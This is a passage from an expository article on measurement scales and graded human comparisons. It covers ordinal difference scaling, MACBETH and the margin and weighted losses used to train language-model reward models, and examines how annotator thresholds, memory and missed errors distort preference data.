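The numbers form an interval scale, but one axiom requires a midpoint between any two alternatives, which no small set of distinct alternatives can provide. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that a set of six household appliances can't satisfy their axioms, though a larger set would come closer. A handful of outputs can't satisfy them either, so passing the testable conditions is evidence for a scale but doesn't strictly guarantee one.

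Suppes and Winet answered the economists by describing choices that would show which of two differences in value is larger. In one, a woman who owns no kitchen appliances receives a toaster and a floor waxer. She may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the improvement from toaster to waffle iron is presumably at least as large as the improvement from waxer to blender. They also proposed asking what someone would pay for each improvement. This requires only that people pay more for larger improvements; value need not be proportional to money.

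The appliance example also assumes that the value of each appliance doesn't depend on what else the woman owns. She is choosing between two pairs, the waffle iron and waxer or the toaster and blender. Without this assumption, her choice wouldn't show how the two differences compare.

They also considered gambles. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between y and x. If they value gambles by their average utility u, then

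$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(z) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(x)$$

which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). When Suppes and two colleagues tried this in an experiment, they found that people had preferences between heads and tails. They had to use a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ instead, and the results were still inconclusive.

Baccelli and Mongin accept the appliance trades as evidence of preference differences but reject the gambles. They argue that choices between gambles reveal attitudes to risk, and that nothing in the axioms for gambles connects these attitudes to how much more someone prefers one outcome to another. This is a good argument about felt differences, but values that describe how people want a system to handle gambles may be more useful when the system must choose between a safe and a risky action.

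They also reject choice frequencies as a measure of differences, citing an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favoring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle. But he always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If frequencies measured differences, two small differences would add up to a very large one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, shares of 55% on the first two comparisons would predict 60% on the third, not 100%. Asking the boy how much better one bicycle is than the other avoids this contradiction, because he can say that the improvement is certain but small.

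Baccelli and Mongin find one of Suppes and Winet's axioms absurd as a statement about preference. It treats the step from x to y as equal to the step from y to x, which implies that someone would be indifferent between an improvement and the matching loss. The axiom is reasonable when people judge only how far apart two things are, as in MLDS. For trades, Baccelli and Mongin recommend a weaker axiom, under which reversing two steps reverses their ranking.

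Suppes and Winet thought some uses of utility didn't need evidence from choices. In some fields, they wrote, there was "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". Their view seems right for language model outputs. An annotator who says that one output is better doesn't buy it or live with the consequences, so ordinary preference labels already rely on what people report. Saying how much better an output is is harder, but it provides the same kind of evidence. Experiments can test whether people make these judgments consistently.

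### Testing the quadruple condition on emotions

Junge and Reisenzein studied this question in *Metric scales for emotion measurement* (2016). Participants compared the intensity of six emotions: pleasantness and disgust from pictures, surprise and amusement from quiz items, and relief and disappointment from lottery results. They saw two stimuli at a time, picked the one that produced the stronger feeling, and chose a category for how much stronger it was.

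Reisenzein and Junge turned these answers into a test. If someone said that picture a was "much more" disgusting than b, and c only "somewhat more" disgusting than d, they counted a–b as the larger difference. They fitted a scale to each participant's answers and used it to find cases where a–b was clearly larger than c–d. In these cases, the quadruple condition requires a–c to be larger than b–d, and they calculated the percentage in which the participant's own answers agreed. They compared this percentage with 10,000 simulations of an observer with the same scale and noise.

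They chose the cases using the fitted scale, which combines many judgments and so contains much less error than any single judgment. The table shows the share of participants whose answers were consistent with the condition.

| Emotion | Participants who passed |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 97% |
| Disappointment | 97% |
| Surprise | 88% |
| Disgust | 81% |
| Relief | 74% |
| Amusement | 71% |

The test wrongly rejects at most about 5% of people whose judgments fit the model, so at least about 95% of participants should pass if everyone's judgments fit. The results for pleasantness and disappointment are as good as anyone could expect. For relief and amusement, more than a quarter of participants failed, over five times as many as chance would explain. Most people's judgments were compatible with an interval scale, but a researcher can't assume that everyone's are.

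The experiment could not test whether people rank differences consistently, because the categories were already in order. Someone who calls one difference "much more" and another "somewhat more" has automatically ranked them, so the rankings can't form a cycle. Emotional intensity is also simpler to judge than the quality of an output, which combines accuracy, tone and much else. Readers who weigh these differently from one comparison to the next might fail these tests more often.

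Junge and Reisenzein also used the fitted scales to check ordinary ratings. If a participant's ratings formed an interval scale, they should rise in a straight line with the fitted scale, apart from random error. Among participants who had passed the quadruple test, only 44% met this standard when rating pleasantness and only 23% when rating disgust, but the average correlation between the ratings and the fitted scale across all six emotions was 0.82. The ratings usually reflected roughly how strong a feeling was, but for most people a rise from 2 to 4 did not represent the same change in feeling as a rise from 6 to 8.

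## Graded comparisons: asking how much better

Junge and Reisenzein's emotion experiments used graded comparisons, in which a person chooses between two items and also picks a category for the size of the difference. People who label language model outputs often do the same, with categories such as "slightly better" and "much better".

A graded comparison requires roughly the judgments Plateau thought people could make. Reisenzein and Junge quote him arguing that we can easily tell which of two sensations is stronger, and whether the difference is great or small, but can't estimate the numerical ratio between them.

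Ordinal difference scaling (ODS) turns graded comparisons into scale values. It assumes that "better" means a larger difference than "slightly better", but makes no assumption about how much larger.

### How ODS works

ODS assumes that a person comparing items i and j forms an impression of the difference between them:

$$\Delta = \psi_j - \psi_i + \varepsilon$$

As in MLDS, the noise ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The person then picks a category according to where Δ falls among the thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and so on, which separate the categories. Researchers can't observe the thresholds, so they estimate them together with the scale values.

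Suppose the person in the five-answer example has thresholds at 0, 1 and 2.5. The second answer seems worse than the first if Δ is below 0, slightly better if Δ is between 0 and 1, better if it is between 1 and 2.5, and much better if it is above 2.5. D is 1.5 units above C and σ is 1, so the probability of "worse" is Φ(0 − 1.5), or 0.07. The probability that Δ is below 1 is Φ(1 − 1.5), or 0.31, so the probability of "slightly better" is 0.31 − 0.07, or 0.24. The table gives the results for four pairs.

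| Pair | True difference | Worse | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| C–D | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| D–E | 3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| A–E | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

To recover the thresholds, we run the calculation backwards. For C–D, 7% of answers fall below the first threshold, 31% below the second and 84% below the third. Φ(x) equals these shares at x = −1.5, −0.5 and 1. The gaps between these values, 1 and 1.5, are the widths of "slightly better" and "better". If the first threshold is at 0, D is 1.5 units above C.

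The same calculation with exact shares for D–E gives −3, −2 and −0.5. The widths are again 1 and 1.5, and the difference is 3. Comparing the widths across pairs is a check on the model. If "better" seemed to cover a wider range for some pairs than for others, either the thresholds or the noise would have changed between pairs.

In practice, a computer fits an ordered probit regression to all the pairs at once by maximum likelihood. This model extends the probit regression used for MLDS from two possible answers to several.

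Graded comparisons can measure differences that are too large for votes, such as the one between D and E. Fifty graded comparisons of that pair would produce about 35 ratings of "much better", 14 of "better" and one of "slightly better". If the thresholds are already known from other pairs, these ratings would place E relative to D with a standard error of about 0.18. Measuring the same difference with votes took two extra answers and 150 votes, and the standard error was 0.37.

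The top category has the same problem as a vote, but at larger differences. Votes reach 99% agreement when two answers are 2.33 units apart, while "much better" reaches 99% at 4.83 units. The person calls E "much better" than A 99.98% of the time, so fifty comparisons of that pair alone could not distinguish a difference of 6 from one of 60. The comparisons of A with D and of D with E place E at 6.

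ODS also takes less work than MLDS. Ten items make 45 pairs but 210 non-overlapping quadruples, and Reisenzein and Junge cite evidence that researchers can leave out about half the pairs without much loss. Unlike standard MLDS, ODS doesn't require knowing the order of the items beforehand.

### Precision in the emotion studies

Reisenzein and Junge summarise several studies in which people made graded comparisons of emotions and also rated each stimulus on an ordinary numerical scale. In one, participants compared disgusting pictures using six categories, from "just barely noticeably more" to "extremely more".

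The difference scales had an average reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that does not come from random error. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference scales could distinguish feelings about half a point apart, while the ratings could at best distinguish feelings a full point apart.

The researchers fitted ODS and MLDS to the same graded comparisons, after converting them to quadruples for MLDS, and the resulting scales correlated above 0.99. Because both models used the same data, this shows only that the choice of model made little difference. A study that also collected real quadruple judgments of the same stimuli provides better evidence for graded comparisons as a task. Its ODS scales were at least as reliable as the MLDS scales from those judgments, and correlated at least as highly with ratings.

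Junge and Reisenzein also used difference scales to test a theory that the strength of relief and disappointment depends on how likely people thought an outcome was and how much they wanted it. Participants played lotteries with different odds and prizes. The table shows the share of participants for whom the theory explained more than 90% of the variation in their feelings.

| Measure of feeling | Participants above 90% |
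|---|---|
| MLDS | 68% |
| Additive functional measurement | 90% |
| Ratings of disappointment | 38% |
| Ratings of relief | 13% |

Additive functional measurement is a version of difference scaling that treats the categories as numbers. The study did not use ODS.

Each score in this test was the average of two ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.79, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.88. Even a perfect theory would then explain only about 88% of the variation for a typical participant, and miss the 90% mark. The poor results for ratings may therefore be due to random error, so they don't show that people use rating scales unevenly.

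The difference scales also use many more judgments than the ratings did. By the standard formula for averaging independent measurements, rating each stimulus five times would raise the reliability from 0.79 to 0.95. Ten stimuli would then need 50 ratings, about as many as the 45 graded comparisons, and each rating involves one stimulus instead of two. Reisenzein and Junge reply that people remember how they rated a picture and repeat the rating, so extra ratings would not be independent. This is a fair point, though people might also remember how they compared two pictures.

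### MACBETH

Decision analysts ask a similar question in MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s. Someone choosing a site for a hospital, for example, compares the sites two at a time. For each pair, they rate the difference in attractiveness as none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme.

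MACBETH looks for scores that make every difference in a higher category larger than every difference in a lower one, and it doesn't model noise. Sometimes no such scores exist, as when someone ranks C above B and B above A but calls the difference between A and B strong and the one between A and C weak. The software then points out the conflict, and the person reconsiders.

Even consistent judgments usually fit many different scales. Suppose the person in our example calls the A–B and B–C differences weak, calls A–C, B–D and C–D moderate, and calls the other five strong. The true values fit these judgments, but so would a scale that put E at 600. MACBETH produces one of these scales, and the person adjusts the scores until the differences look right.

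This works well for one careful person with a few options. It would be hard to use with thousands of labels from paid annotators, because someone has to reconsider each conflict. ODS treats conflicts as noise and estimates the distances from how often they occur.

### Margins and weights

Meta collected graded comparisons for the reward models behind Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. The labels in *Llama 2* (2023) were "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used them to add a margin, m, to the Bradley-Terry loss. If r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs, the loss for one pair is

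$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r - m)}\right)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried one set of margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels. The ordinary loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two outputs have equal scores. With a margin of 3, the loss is still 0.69 when the chosen output scores 3 higher than the other, so training pushes the scores further apart.

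The reward models predicted people's choices more accurately for pairs with stronger labels. The labels are therefore related to how easy a pair is to judge, but accuracy can't show whether the gaps in score match how much better people found one output than the other.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 add similar labels to an existing dataset. Training with margins raised accuracy on the dataset's human choices from 60.8% to 61.7%. Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because the improvement shrank as data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 2026, Lambert still lists the margin loss as a variant of the standard method.

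Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced a different loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 for pairs rated "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

Weights affect the scores when labels conflict. Suppose nine readers find output X slightly better than Y, and one finds Y much better than X. The ordinary loss is lowest when the score gap predicts 90% of votes for X. The scaled loss counts the one strong vote as three, so it is lowest when the gap predicts 75%. This gives strong preferences more influence, but it doesn't increase the target gap when everyone strongly prefers the same output.

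The researchers compared the losses on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two outputs the higher score. Reward models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. The researchers also used the three losses to train language models directly. On Arena Hard, a benchmark on which another language model judges the outputs, these models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points, so the choice of loss made no detectable difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on a successor dataset, kept the scaled loss.

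Some researchers use graded labels mainly to find clear cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared personalised outputs, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They preferred the same output again in 73.9% of the pairs they had first labelled "much better" and 58.6% of those they had labelled "slightly better". With 75 repeated comparisons in all, this difference could easily be due to chance. Even in the "much better" pairs, people did not prefer the same output again more than a quarter of the time. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs.

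### When categories become numbers

Weights of 1, 2 and 3 assume that the categories are equally spaced. *HelpSteer2-Preference* already makes this assumption when it combines labels. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result, so two labels of "slightly better" and one of "much better" became "better".

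We can test this assumption on the five answers. Suppose the person also has three categories for "worse", with thresholds that mirror those for "better", and we code the six categories from −3 to 3 with no 0. Over many comparisons, A–D and D–E each average 2.67. If the codes measured distance, A–E would average 5.33, but it averages 3.00 because no code is higher than 3. The average for A–D is also only 2.2 times the average for A–B, when the true ratio is 3.

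Assuming equal spacing is not always harmful. In the lottery study, the method that treated categories as numbers fitted the theory for more participants than MLDS did. Reisenzein and Junge suggest that graded comparisons may contain more than ordinal information, which would be true if people spaced their categories fairly evenly and rarely needed a category beyond the top one. The second condition seems less likely to hold when outputs range from dangerous to excellent.

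Averaging also removes contested pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar labels were more than two points apart, and then the 22% that averaged close to zero. It measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878. Choosing the most similar labels and discarding the most divided pairs would make almost any labels agree better, which explains much of this rise, so the raw figure is the better guide to how far people agree about preference strength.

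This version of kappa also relies on equal spacing. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used it to compare an AI judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of stories and other creative texts. Kappa was 0.544 for how well the texts followed instructions but only 0.078 for creative quality. On creative quality, the judge and the reviewers favored the same side in 40% of pairs, so the low kappa can't be due to spacing alone.

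### One reader's "slightly better" is another's "better"

People can also place the thresholds differently. Suppose a second reader has the same scale values and noise as the person in our example, but is more reserved, with thresholds at 0, 2 and 5. The table shows how the two readers label C–D.

| Reader | Worse | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at 0, 1 and 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
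| Thresholds at 0, 2 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The first reader says "better" or "much better" 69% of the time and the second 31% of the time, although they feel the same difference. If the second, more reserved reader labels medical answers and the first labels poems, the scaled loss will give the poems more weight.

One person's thresholds may also drift. Reisenzein and Junge sketch a model in which people judge a difference by matching it to remembered examples of small and large differences, and recall recent examples more easily. Someone who has just read several terrible outputs might then need a larger difference before saying "much better".

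With enough labels from each annotator, researchers could estimate each annotator's thresholds separately. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach. It jointly estimates the true categories and how often each annotator uses each label when the true category is, say, "better". From these frequencies it calculates a reliability score for each annotator: how often their label matches the true category, averaged over categories.

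This score could be misleading for graded labels. A reserved annotator who always says "slightly better" when the true category is "better", and "better" when it is "much better", would score badly despite being consistent. A researcher could still use the estimated frequencies to translate that annotator's labels. Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger would avoid the need for thresholds.

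### Estimating thresholds in a reward model

Afsharrad and colleagues in effect apply ODS to reward models. They assume that the gap between two outputs' scores, plus logistic noise, determines which label an annotator picks, and they estimate the thresholds while training the reward model. They object that existing losses are not based on any account of how people choose labels and require margins or weights to be picked by hand.

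Soft labels convert each category to a probability. For example, "slightly better" might mean that 75% of people would prefer the chosen output. But this confuses how strongly people prefer an output with how many people prefer it.

The table compares the losses for a pair labelled "slightly better" as the gap in scores grows. The scaled loss has a weight of 1, the margin is 1, the soft label is 75%, and the thresholds for "slightly better" are 0 and 1.

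| Gap in scores | Scaled loss | Margin loss | Soft label | Estimated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 5.47 |

Only changes within a column matter. The scaled and margin losses keep falling as the gap widens, so neither penalizes a reward model for scoring a slightly better output far above the other. The other two losses rise when the gap is too large for the label, which is the best argument for estimating thresholds.

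In ODS, people's inconsistency sets the unit of the scale. When the dataset has only one label per pair, a large reward model can fit nearly every training label, which leaves almost no inconsistency to measure. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model fits all the labels, multiplying every score and threshold by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the scores can grow without limit. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. The penalty then largely sets the unit, so the size of the scores is a poor measure of how noisy the annotators were.

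They tested the method on two sets of graded labels, with three language models and two benchmarks. Their best version, which has mirrored thresholds for "better" and "worse", had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons. The margin, scaled and soft-label methods each did best in at least one of the other five, and many of the differences were small. These results give some support to estimating thresholds but don't show that it is reliably better at predicting which output people prefer.

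Predicting preference strength is a more relevant test. On 448 pairs from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the method, which estimates thresholds during training, predicted the exact label out of seven 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers added thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. A model that always predicted "equal" would come within one level about 55% of the time, because about 55% of pairs in the full dataset have a combined label of "equal" or "slightly better". Only estimating thresholds during training does better than this baseline.

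Another result is less convincing. When the ordinary Bradley-Terry model preferred the wrong output on RewardBench, it did so by 3.83 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the new method. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the new method makes much milder errors. But the unit of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and the penalty on thresholds keeps the new model's scores small. A fair comparison would first divide each model's errors by the typical gap between its scores. The new method did make fewer errors, 282 instead of 433, and that comparison doesn't depend on the unit.

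They also moved every training label one level up or down at random, and RewardBench accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that the thresholds absorb annotators' systematic biases. But the shifts were random, whereas a reserved reader's labels would all move in the same direction. A one-level shift can also turn "slightly better" into "equal" but can't reverse a preference. A simpler explanation is that RewardBench accuracy depends very little on whether the strength labels are correct.

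### Comparing two outputs or rating each one

A developer could skip comparisons, have people rate each output separately, and subtract the ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated both outputs for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing them, which allows a direct test. The difference in ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded comparison. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the 92.7% for one trained with the scaled loss.

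The comparisons did add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one output in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But the high correlation may be partly due to the procedure, because people who have just rated two outputs 4 and 2 will probably try to be consistent when they compare them.

The most careful test of ratings against pairwise comparisons in 2026 was Zhao, Lin and colleagues' *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

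Ratings were better for placing the paintings on a common scale, because comparisons within one category can't show whether its best painting is better than the best in another. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

High agreement on comparisons can also mean that the pairs were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed 95% of the time about which of two captions fitted its image better, but in many pairs the captions differed widely in quality. For AI judges, the format may matter less. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had language models assess replies to hateful posts one at a time or in pairs. After the researchers converted the single scores to pairwise choices, the two methods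 did not differ significantly in agreement with the reference labels.

These three 2026 studies all tested whether judges agree on which item is better. The experts comparing paintings, for instance, could choose either painting or a tie, but could not say how much better one was. A stronger test of preference strength would have one group of readers rate a set of outputs and another group make graded comparisons of them, then check which set of differences better predicts new quadruple judgments.

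## What changes when the stimuli are texts

Grey patches and tones suit difference scaling unusually well. An instrument can order them, they differ in only one respect, and people can judge a pair in a couple of seconds and then forget it. Model outputs have none of these advantages. Some of the resulting problems have good solutions, but others can distort a scale without an obvious sign.

### An order nobody knows in advance

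Standard MLDS requires a researcher to rank the stimuli from lowest to highest in advance, but answers to a prompt have no known order.

Putting two similar answers in the wrong order does little harm. Suppose a researcher wrongly lists the five answers as A, C, B, D, E and uses the five quadruples whose pairs do not overlap in that order. With exact percentages, the regression puts D at about 0.45 instead of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. It also puts C above B, so the researcher can spot the mistake, correct the list and refit the scale.

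A mistake in ranking an answer is harder to catch when that answer is far from the rest. Suppose the researcher ranks E, the best answer, as the worst. Every pair containing E will seem to differ greatly, but the same would be true if E were terrible, so the judgments barely contradict the ranking. The fitted scale then puts E far below A. If people say only which pair differs more, a scale and its mirror image always fit equally well, so researchers need an ordinary vote to tell which end is better.

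A list that is right for one reader can also be wrong for another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people chose the more persuasive of two model-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even on the pairs that an AI judge had placed furthest apart, they agreed only 58% of the time. Experts comparing long research reports agreed more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

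These figures do not prove that readers rank answers in different orders, because the experts' disagreement could be mostly noise. If two readers share the same scale values and compare answers 1 unit apart, each picks the better answer 84% of the time, so they agree 73% of the time. But a researcher who uses one list for everybody is assuming that the disagreement is mostly noise.

The safest fix is to have each reader put the answers in order themselves. Sorting eight answers takes at most 17 ordinary comparisons, and mistakes about similar answers matter little. ODS avoids the problem because it needs no ordered list. Researchers could also follow the work on images by inserting one, two or three factual errors into copies of one good answer. This gives a known order, but the scale would then measure reactions to planted errors, which may differ from reactions to real outputs.

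### Quality has several parts

MLDS gives each stimulus a single number, but outputs differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar the outputs were in 90 pairs. The ratings depended mostly on the outputs' content, but also on how it was expressed. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) measures the perceived quality of machine translations and summaries, using four factors for each. It suggests that one factor, complexity, works differently in the two tasks, because simple language makes a translation more fluent while a summary needs some depth.

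One number may still be enough if readers judge overall quality, because they combine the parts themselves. It is less likely to be enough if they judge how different two answers are, because those judgments can violate the six-point condition, as in the earlier example with tone and accuracy.

Haghiri and colleagues propose ordinal embedding for stimuli that vary in several ways. This machine learning method gives each item a position on a map with two or more dimensions. People answer triad questions of Torgerson's kind: is item i more like j or more like k? If someone answers j, the positions y should satisfy

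$$\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert < \lVert y_i - y_k \rVert$$

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. A computer starts from trial positions and moves the points until they agree with the answers as well as possible. Nobody has to name the dimensions or know the order of the items.

A single answer rules out very few maps, but by the researchers' rule of thumb, placing 15 items on a two-dimensional map takes only about 120 triads. An older method, which needs a ranking of all 105 distances, would take about 700. For stimuli that lie on a line, ordinal embedding worked about as well as MLDS.

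The map shows which outputs are alike, not which are better. Rotating, flipping or enlarging it leaves every comparison of distances unchanged, so no direction on it means "better". Readers could therefore give identical answers to every similarity question and still prefer different outputs. Suppose reply Y is 4 units more accurate than reply Z, and Z is 3 units warmer than Y, so that they are 5 units apart on the map by Pythagoras' theorem. A reader who cares only about accuracy prefers Y by 4 units, and one who cares only about warmth prefers Z by 3. A third reader, who values 3 units of accuracy as much as 4 of warmth, would count Y's advantage in accuracy as worth 5.33 units of warmth and prefer Y by 2.33.

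To predict preferences from positions, researchers also need choices or graded comparisons of the same outputs, which let them estimate how much each direction matters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* estimates weights in this way, but for features instead of directions in an embedding. A language model helped score each pair on twelve features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user, and the researchers fitted a weight to each feature from people's choices. The weighted features correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices weren't used in the fitting, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge that chose directly.

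Fixed weights imply that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same. This is implausible for length, since a reader may find 50 words too few and 5,000 too many. The weights may also differ between readers.

A simpler solution is to ask about one quality at a time. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used an existing collection of 1,271 arguments that crowdworkers had compared separately for logic, persuasiveness and how much they helped resolve a disagreement. Each quality has its own Bradley-Terry scale. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used similar comparisons of fear in survey answers, negativity in campaign adverts and grandstanding in congressional hearings.

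Separate scales do not show how much accuracy a reader would give up for a warmer tone. A researcher could use quadruple judgments to ask which is the bigger improvement overall, correcting a date in one answer or removing an insult from another. Enough such comparisons would show how large a gain in tone equals a given gain in accuracy.

### Readers remember

Psychophysicists reduce noise by repeating trials, as when one observer made 990 judgments about eleven scatterplots. Repetition helps only if the observer makes each judgment anew instead of recalling an earlier one. That is plausible for scatterplots that look alike, but much less plausible for a memorable text, such as an answer to someone asking whether to leave a job.

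Suppose the person in the five-answer example compares B and C fifty times. If they judge the answers afresh each time, about 35 votes favor C, which gives the true distance of 0.5. If they remember their first choice and repeat it every time, the fifty votes contain no more information than one. The result is then 50 to 0, with a 31% chance of favoring the wrong answer.

Partial memory also makes people look more consistent than they are. Two fresh judgments of B and C agree 57% of the time. If the person remembers and repeats their first answer half the time when asked again, agreement rises to 79%. A researcher who didn't know about the repetition would conclude that B and C are 1.17 units apart, more than twice the true distance.

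In the similarity study, Qiu and colleagues showed each person three pairs a second time, after at least twelve other items and with the two outputs' positions swapped. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical to the first, and none differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated their judgments after three days, they chose the same output in only 68% of 75 comparisons, though some of the other choices became ties. The longer gap may have let people forget their first answers, but the tasks were different, so we can't tell from these results how much of the consistency came from memory.

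Some ratings barely seem to measure a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at people who had rated the same output to the same prompt more than once. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in over half of them the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that a fitted scale may assign a precise value to an output that has no stable value for the reader.

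People may also remember their choices less well than researchers fear. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between two AI responses and then explained their choice. On 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. Yet some of their explanations fitted the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it. So people can fail to recall a choice and still be influenced by what they read.

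Leaving several days between repeats and switching the sides should reduce copying. MLDS can also work without exact repeats, because each stimulus appears in many different quadruples. Eight answers make 70 non-overlapping quadruples, and each answer appears in 35 of them. But if a reader misunderstands an answer at first, that mistake may affect all 35 judgments. Collecting more judgments from that reader will not average it out, and the usual standard errors will be too small. A new reader is a better check, provided the researcher can separate differences in taste from noise.

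### Errors that only some readers see

Thurstone's model and MLDS both assume that noise varies smoothly, so small misjudgments are common and large ones rare. This assumption does not fit factual errors in a text, which a reader either notices or misses.

For example, an answer, F, might give clear medical advice but contain a dosage error. F is worth 6 to a reader who misses the error and −4 to one who sees it, and each reader has a 30% chance of seeing it. Answer D is worth 3. Readers who miss the error nearly always prefer F to D, and those who see it nearly always prefer D, so F wins about 70% of the votes. Thurstone's formula converts that share into a lead of about 0.5 for F, even though a reader who sees the error considers F 7 units worse than D.

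F's average value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3, the same as D's, so the 0.5 is not even the average opinion. Giving F its own, larger noise, as in Case III, doesn't help, because a normal curve centered on 3 would predict a tie with D.

The table compares F with four of the original answers.

| Compared with | F's lead if the reader misses the error | F's lead if the reader sees it | Votes for F | F's lead by Thurstone's formula |
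|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 6 | −4 | 70% | 0.52 |
| C (1.5) | 4.5 | −5.5 | 70% | 0.52 |
| D (3) | 3 | −7 | 70% | 0.52 |
| E (6) | 0 | −10 | 35% | −0.39 |

The votes put F the same distance above A, C and D, even though those three answers are far apart. An answer that loses the same share of votes to poor answers and good ones probably has a feature that some readers miss or that divides them by taste. Pointing out the error to the readers who preferred F would help distinguish these explanations, because many should change their minds if they had missed it.

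Graded comparisons show the problem more directly. With the thresholds from the earlier example, and matching thresholds for "worse", 48% of readers would call F "much better" than D, 20% "better" and 30% "much worse". Fewer than 2% would choose a label between "better" and "much worse". ODS could not fit these labels well because it assumes a single peak, but a researcher who looked at the labels before fitting a scale would see two groups of readers.

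Repetition makes the problem worse. If each reading gives a new 30% chance of noticing the error, a reader who reads F in seven different pairs has a 92% chance of noticing it. Once they do, F is worth −4 to them instead of 6. Their judgments before and after that fall on two different scales, and a single fit would mix them.

Readers can miss obvious flaws. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who gave 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another to a response that merely repeated the prompt. In Wu's experiment, one person chose an explanation that people once associated Venus with Lucifer. When the page then showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

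Collecting more votes from similar readers would only measure the 70% more precisely. It is better to have a qualified reviewer mark the errors before readers compare the answers. The marks may make small mistakes seem too important, so the reviewer should also explain the likely consequences. Researchers can plant errors to estimate how many readers notice mistakes of a given kind. If readers catch only 30% of planted dosage errors, their preferences between medical answers are weak evidence of which answer is safer.

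### Hours of reading

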